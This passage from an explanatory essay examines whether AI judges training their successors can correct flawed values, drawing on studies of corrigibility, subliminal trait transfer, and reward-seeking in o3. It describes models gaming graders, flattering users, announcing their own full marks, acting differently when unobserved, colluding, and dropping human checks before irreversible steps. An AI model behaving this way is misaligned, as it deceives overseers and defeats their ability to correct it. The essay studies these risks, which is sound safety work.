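Training also changes the answers after the audit. Suppose the judge from the earlier example accepted 30% of bad answers during the audit but now accepts 60%, because the policy has learned to write more persuasive ones. If the share of good answers is still 70%, the judge's pass rate rises from 75.5% to 84.5%. A developer who corrects that figure with the old error rates will conclude that 84% of the answers are good. Deliberate attacks can change the answers even more. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study by Schwinn and colleagues in which judges of harmfulness sometimes did little better than chance on answers produced by attempts to break a model's safeguards.

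A developer can respond by drawing fresh random samples from the current policy throughout training. These samples will reveal the judge's growing error rate only if human reviewers still recognise bad answers after training has made those answers more persuasive.

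## Can the loop correct a judge whose values are wrong?

Developers would need fewer human audits if a judge with slightly wrong values could correct those values as each model trained the next. Some researchers expect this to happen with models that are disposed to seek human correction. The evidence suggests that the loop can remove faults the judge already rates as faults, but there is little reason to expect it to remove faults the judge wrongly rates as good qualities.

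Suppose a judge's constitution requires it to prefer kind answers. The judge identifies kindness correctly in most respects, but it also counts agreeing with an upset user as kind. When someone writes that their sister ruined the family by missing a birthday dinner, the judge prefers the reply that takes the user's side.

### Three kinds of circularity

If a developer asked this judge to review 1,000 of its own verdicts, it would probably approve of rewarding the partisan reply, because the same idea of kindness produces both the verdict and the review. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar case in 2000. A driver reads her petrol gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and counts this as a correct reading. After a month she has counted every reading as correct, and she would have done so even if the gauge were broken.

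Self-review can expose an inconsistent judge, such as one whose verdict depends on the order of the answers, but a perfectly consistent judge can still have the wrong values.

Checking human judgement involves the same circularity. William Alston argued in 1986 that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on the senses, though this doesn't mean people should distrust them. Michael Bergmann later argued that such circular reasoning can be harmless for someone with no reason to doubt the source, but can't resolve a doubt that someone already has. Developers have plenty of reasons to doubt AI judges, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on the judge, such as human verdicts withheld from it.

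Using a judge to train its successor is circular in a different way, because the labels affect the successor whether or not anyone trusts the judge. A mediocre chess teacher can have a pupil who becomes much better, because the pupil also learns from winning and losing games. The circularity does harm when the judge is the successor's only source of correction. If the judge sides with upset users, the successor then learns to do the same and teaches it to the next model. Human labels for such conversations could correct the error in any round, if the developer trains on them or uses them to reject a bad successor.

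Developers can also reason in a circle by treating agreement among judges with a shared origin as confirmation. Wittgenstein described a similar mistake, in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. If several judges learned about kindness from the same web pages, their agreement is no evidence against a mistake in those pages. It is still some evidence against mistakes that each judge picked up separately. To find a shared mistake, developers need evidence from another source, for example from asking users a month later whether the advice helped.

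### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, made the optimistic argument in a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible model helps people find and fix its mistakes and doesn't resist when they change it or shut it down. He argues that if people ask such a model to help train its successor, it will tell them what it is unsure about and try to make the successor at least as easy to correct, because that is what they want. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a model that starts close enough to being corrigible should become more so over time.

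A made-up equation shows what this would require. Let error be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a model is from being fully corrigible, and suppose that

next error = error × (0.5 + error)

A model that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.36, then 0.31, then 0.25, and continues towards zero. One that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.66, then 0.77, then 0.97. The edge of the basin is at 0.5. The optimistic argument holds only if real training has a basin like this and current models are inside it.

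Two points support the argument. Willingness to accept correction is much narrower than the whole of human values, so developers may find it easier to get roughly right. A model can also accept checks on all its values without identifying which ones are wrong. The judge in the birthday example could be wrong about kindness and still flag the case because it has learned that people disagree about family quarrels.

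Some experiments also suggest that good traits learned in training can generalise. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios, and that it improved on several broader tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models, possibly because their training data was too poor or because newer models had less room to improve. People chose the traits in these experiments, so the results support the claim that good traits generalise but don't show that a model would correct a bad trait by itself.

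Christiano's argument also relies on people. The model improves by learning what its overseers want, and if nobody reads the pairs, it can learn this only from the constitution and occasional audits. It can flag cases for human review when it is uncertain, but a judge with high confidence about the birthday dinner won't flag it. Replacing human labellers therefore removes part of what was supposed to bring the model back towards good values.

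### Errors that look like virtues

Suppose one possible successor gently tells the user that a missed dinner may not have been a betrayal. The judge rates this reply as cold and gives a higher score to a successor that takes the user's side. The judge is scoring for kindness, not resisting correction, and by its own standard each round produces a kinder model.

A judge can make the same mistake about corrigibility. If it treats apologising and agreeing as signs that a model accepts correction, training may produce a model that apologises readily but doesn't change its behaviour. This is a worse error than a mistaken idea of kindness, because corrigibility was supposed to make the model's other traits correctable. Young, who derived a ceiling on self-improvement, also warns that a constitution may bring out a stand-in for true values that only satisfies the prompt.

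Training can also strengthen traits that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the answers, it reduces to

change in the trait's average level = Cov(growth, trait)

An answer's growth is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The flattering share rises to 24%, and this change of 0.04 equals the covariance between growth and whether an answer flatters. The result is the same whether the reward favoured flattery or something that tends to occur alongside it.

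Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Training had reinforced the habit because following suggestions earned more reward than guessing would have.

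Corrigibility could spread or decline in the same way. Suppose an agent asks a person before taking an irreversible step in 20% of its answers, and the judge slightly prefers answers that finish the job without asking. If each update multiplies the probability of asking by 0.9, the share falls to 18% after one update and about 7% after ten. This can happen even if nobody rewards disobedience. For corrigibility to persist, the judge must on average rate corrigible answers at least as highly as the others in each round.

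A toy experiment shows how far a loop can drift without a stated standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models were very different. Some claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. The answers within each run were largely consistent with one another, so consistency would not have shown that a run had gone well.

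This is evidence against the idea that self-judging naturally leads to one good set of values, but weaker evidence against Christiano's argument, which concerns models that already seek correction and have people to provide it. The starting point may matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning. If training mainly strengthens existing habits, it may preserve a model's tendency to flatter users as well as its good habits.

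### What judges pass on

A judge gets some of its values from the model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten open reward models using lists of words that psychologists associate with different values. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, such as care and belonging. The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same preference data by the same procedure. The researchers traced it to the underlying Llama and Gemma models.

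So two developers could use identical human labels and still get judges with different values. Favouring agency or communion is not a mistake in itself, but choosing a base model partly means choosing values that nobody has written down. If a loop starts from Llama, nothing obvious in the process would reveal that it gives agency too much weight.

A model can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained another copy of the same base model on those numbers. The second model named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect generally required both models to start from the same base. The data contained no references to owls, so filtering for them couldn't prevent the effect.

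A student model doesn't always pick up an exact copy of its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied teacher models that preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. The preference a student picked up first could later give way to a preference for one of the related colours. It is unknown whether values can shift in the same way, but it would matter if a teacher's corrigibility became mere agreeableness in the student.

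These experiments used text written by the teacher, whereas a judge in reinforcement learning supplies only scores. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that scores alone can pass on a judge's preferences. They told a judge that it loved a certain animal, then had it score lists of invented words or numbers written by a small student model. They repeated this with a judge told that it loved a different animal, and compared how far each student's preferences had moved towards its own judge's animal.

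The judges' preferences affected scores in ways a reader would never notice. In the runs with invented words, a judge favoured strings that shared letters with its animal's name. In the runs with numbers, the animal in the judge's instructions changed which sizes of number it favoured. In simplified form, the first training step changes the student's preference by about

learning rate × sum of (judge's extra credit for an answer × that answer's pull on the preference)

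An answer has a positive pull if making the student more likely to give it also makes the student favour the animal more. The judge passes on the trait when it happens to score such answers higher.

Of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of string and pair of animals, 17 showed a clear effect. In two of these combinations, Kim and Choi removed the difference between the judges so that both students received the same reward, and the effect disappeared. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in the two combinations they tested. A ranking contains much the same information as a set of preference labels, so switching from scores to labels may not prevent the effect.

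Kim and Choi detected no effect in any single combination when the judge came from another model family. They also detected none with larger judges, even from the student's own family. So the danger seems greatest when the judge and the policy start from the same network, as in self-judging, and a developer can reduce it by using a different model as the judge.

The effects were also small. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' answers rarely changed. The judges scored each list by the probability they assigned to it, and these scores may carry more incidental information than ordinary judgments of quality.

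The researchers then repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed a clear effect, but in two of them the student moved away from what its judge favoured. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's hidden traits will reach the policy unchanged, or even in the same direction, and has less reason to hope that the judge's good traits will reliably carry over.

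### Models that aim at approval

So far the judge has sincerely applied a mistaken standard. A model may instead learn to produce whatever it believes will score well, which researchers call reward-seeking. If the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers, so training rewards both equally. A reward-seeking model could also look corrigible in every round, because its developers reward corrigibility.

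Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that follow their developers. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it seeks reward.

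The researchers used documents because telling a model directly what its grader rewards can reveal that it is being tested. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. To check the method, the researchers also trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

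They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, during training. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything in the documents.

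The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and it comes from only one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect and didn't find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The o3 result also comes from training for capabilities, not on an AI judge's preference labels. But a model with this tendency would make a poor judge, because its verdicts would depend on what it predicted its own grader would reward. It could apply the constitution faithfully in every audit and differently when it predicted that nobody was checking.

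Researchers are also trying to explain why such tendencies spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help researchers compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

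*Physics of RL* suggests that varied training can push a model towards reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward helps in almost every task, whereas a habit like writing short functions helps only in programming. In a toy model, sufficiently varied training made reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it was very rare at the start. This is awkward for developers, who usually add variety hoping the model will learn the intended aim.

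Training may not produce reward-seeking, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit a behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating. A model can then earn the reward without learning to disobey its instructions, so training puts good motives at less of a disadvantage.

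### Do the methods fail together?

A developer who doubts the judge might add critics, weaker supervisors and other safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. If ten safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail in 10% of cases, the same as a single safeguard. As with a panel of judges, the overall risk can't be lower than the probability of a condition that defeats every safeguard.

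Dung and Mai assess seven methods against seven conditions. The table shows their verdicts on five methods meant to supervise models. "Yes" means the method may fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
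| Models learn to deceive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging isn't much easier than doing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training generalises badly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this account, replacing human labellers with a judge adds the risk of collusion without removing any of the other risks. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, so combining them may protect a developer less than it seems to.

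The table records judgements rather than measurements, and it doesn't show how likely each condition is. It probably rates amplification too favourably. Dung and Mai assume that amplification teaches a model its abilities without ordinary pretraining, which is far from current practice. They also warn in the text that models trained this way may be prone to deception and collusion, although their table marks the method as free of both problems.

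They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes those patterns. This could supply evidence that doesn't come from the judge's verdicts. But by their analysis, both methods can fail when good behaviour in training generalises badly, which is how a reward-seeking model would fail.

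### What would tell the two accounts apart?

Rising scores can't settle the question, because scores would rise under either account. Researchers could learn more by giving each of several copies of a model a different value error that people can recognise, such as treating flattery as kindness. Each copy would judge and train its successor for several rounds under the same constitution, while the researchers kept a set of human verdicts out of the loop.

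If the optimistic account is right, the errors should shrink and the copies should become more alike. For example, a copy that disagrees with the human verdicts on 20% of cases might disagree on 14% after one round and 10% after two. If the pessimistic account is right, the errors should persist or grow, or the copies should agree with one another without getting closer to the human verdicts. Researchers should also plant errors in corrigibility, since the optimistic argument depends on that trait surviving.

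They would need to repeat Højmark and colleagues' test after each round. A corrigible model should keep accepting correction after learning that the grader no longer rewards doing so. If it stops, the falling error rate only showed that the model had learned what the grader rewarded.

Planted errors may be easier to remove than natural ones, because a model could return to what it learned in pretraining. A harder test would run the loop separately on a Llama model and a Gemma model, which lean differently towards agency and communion. If both moved towards the human verdicts, rather than further in their own directions, that would be much better evidence for a basin of attraction. This experiment still couldn't detect an error that the people who supplied the verdicts also make.
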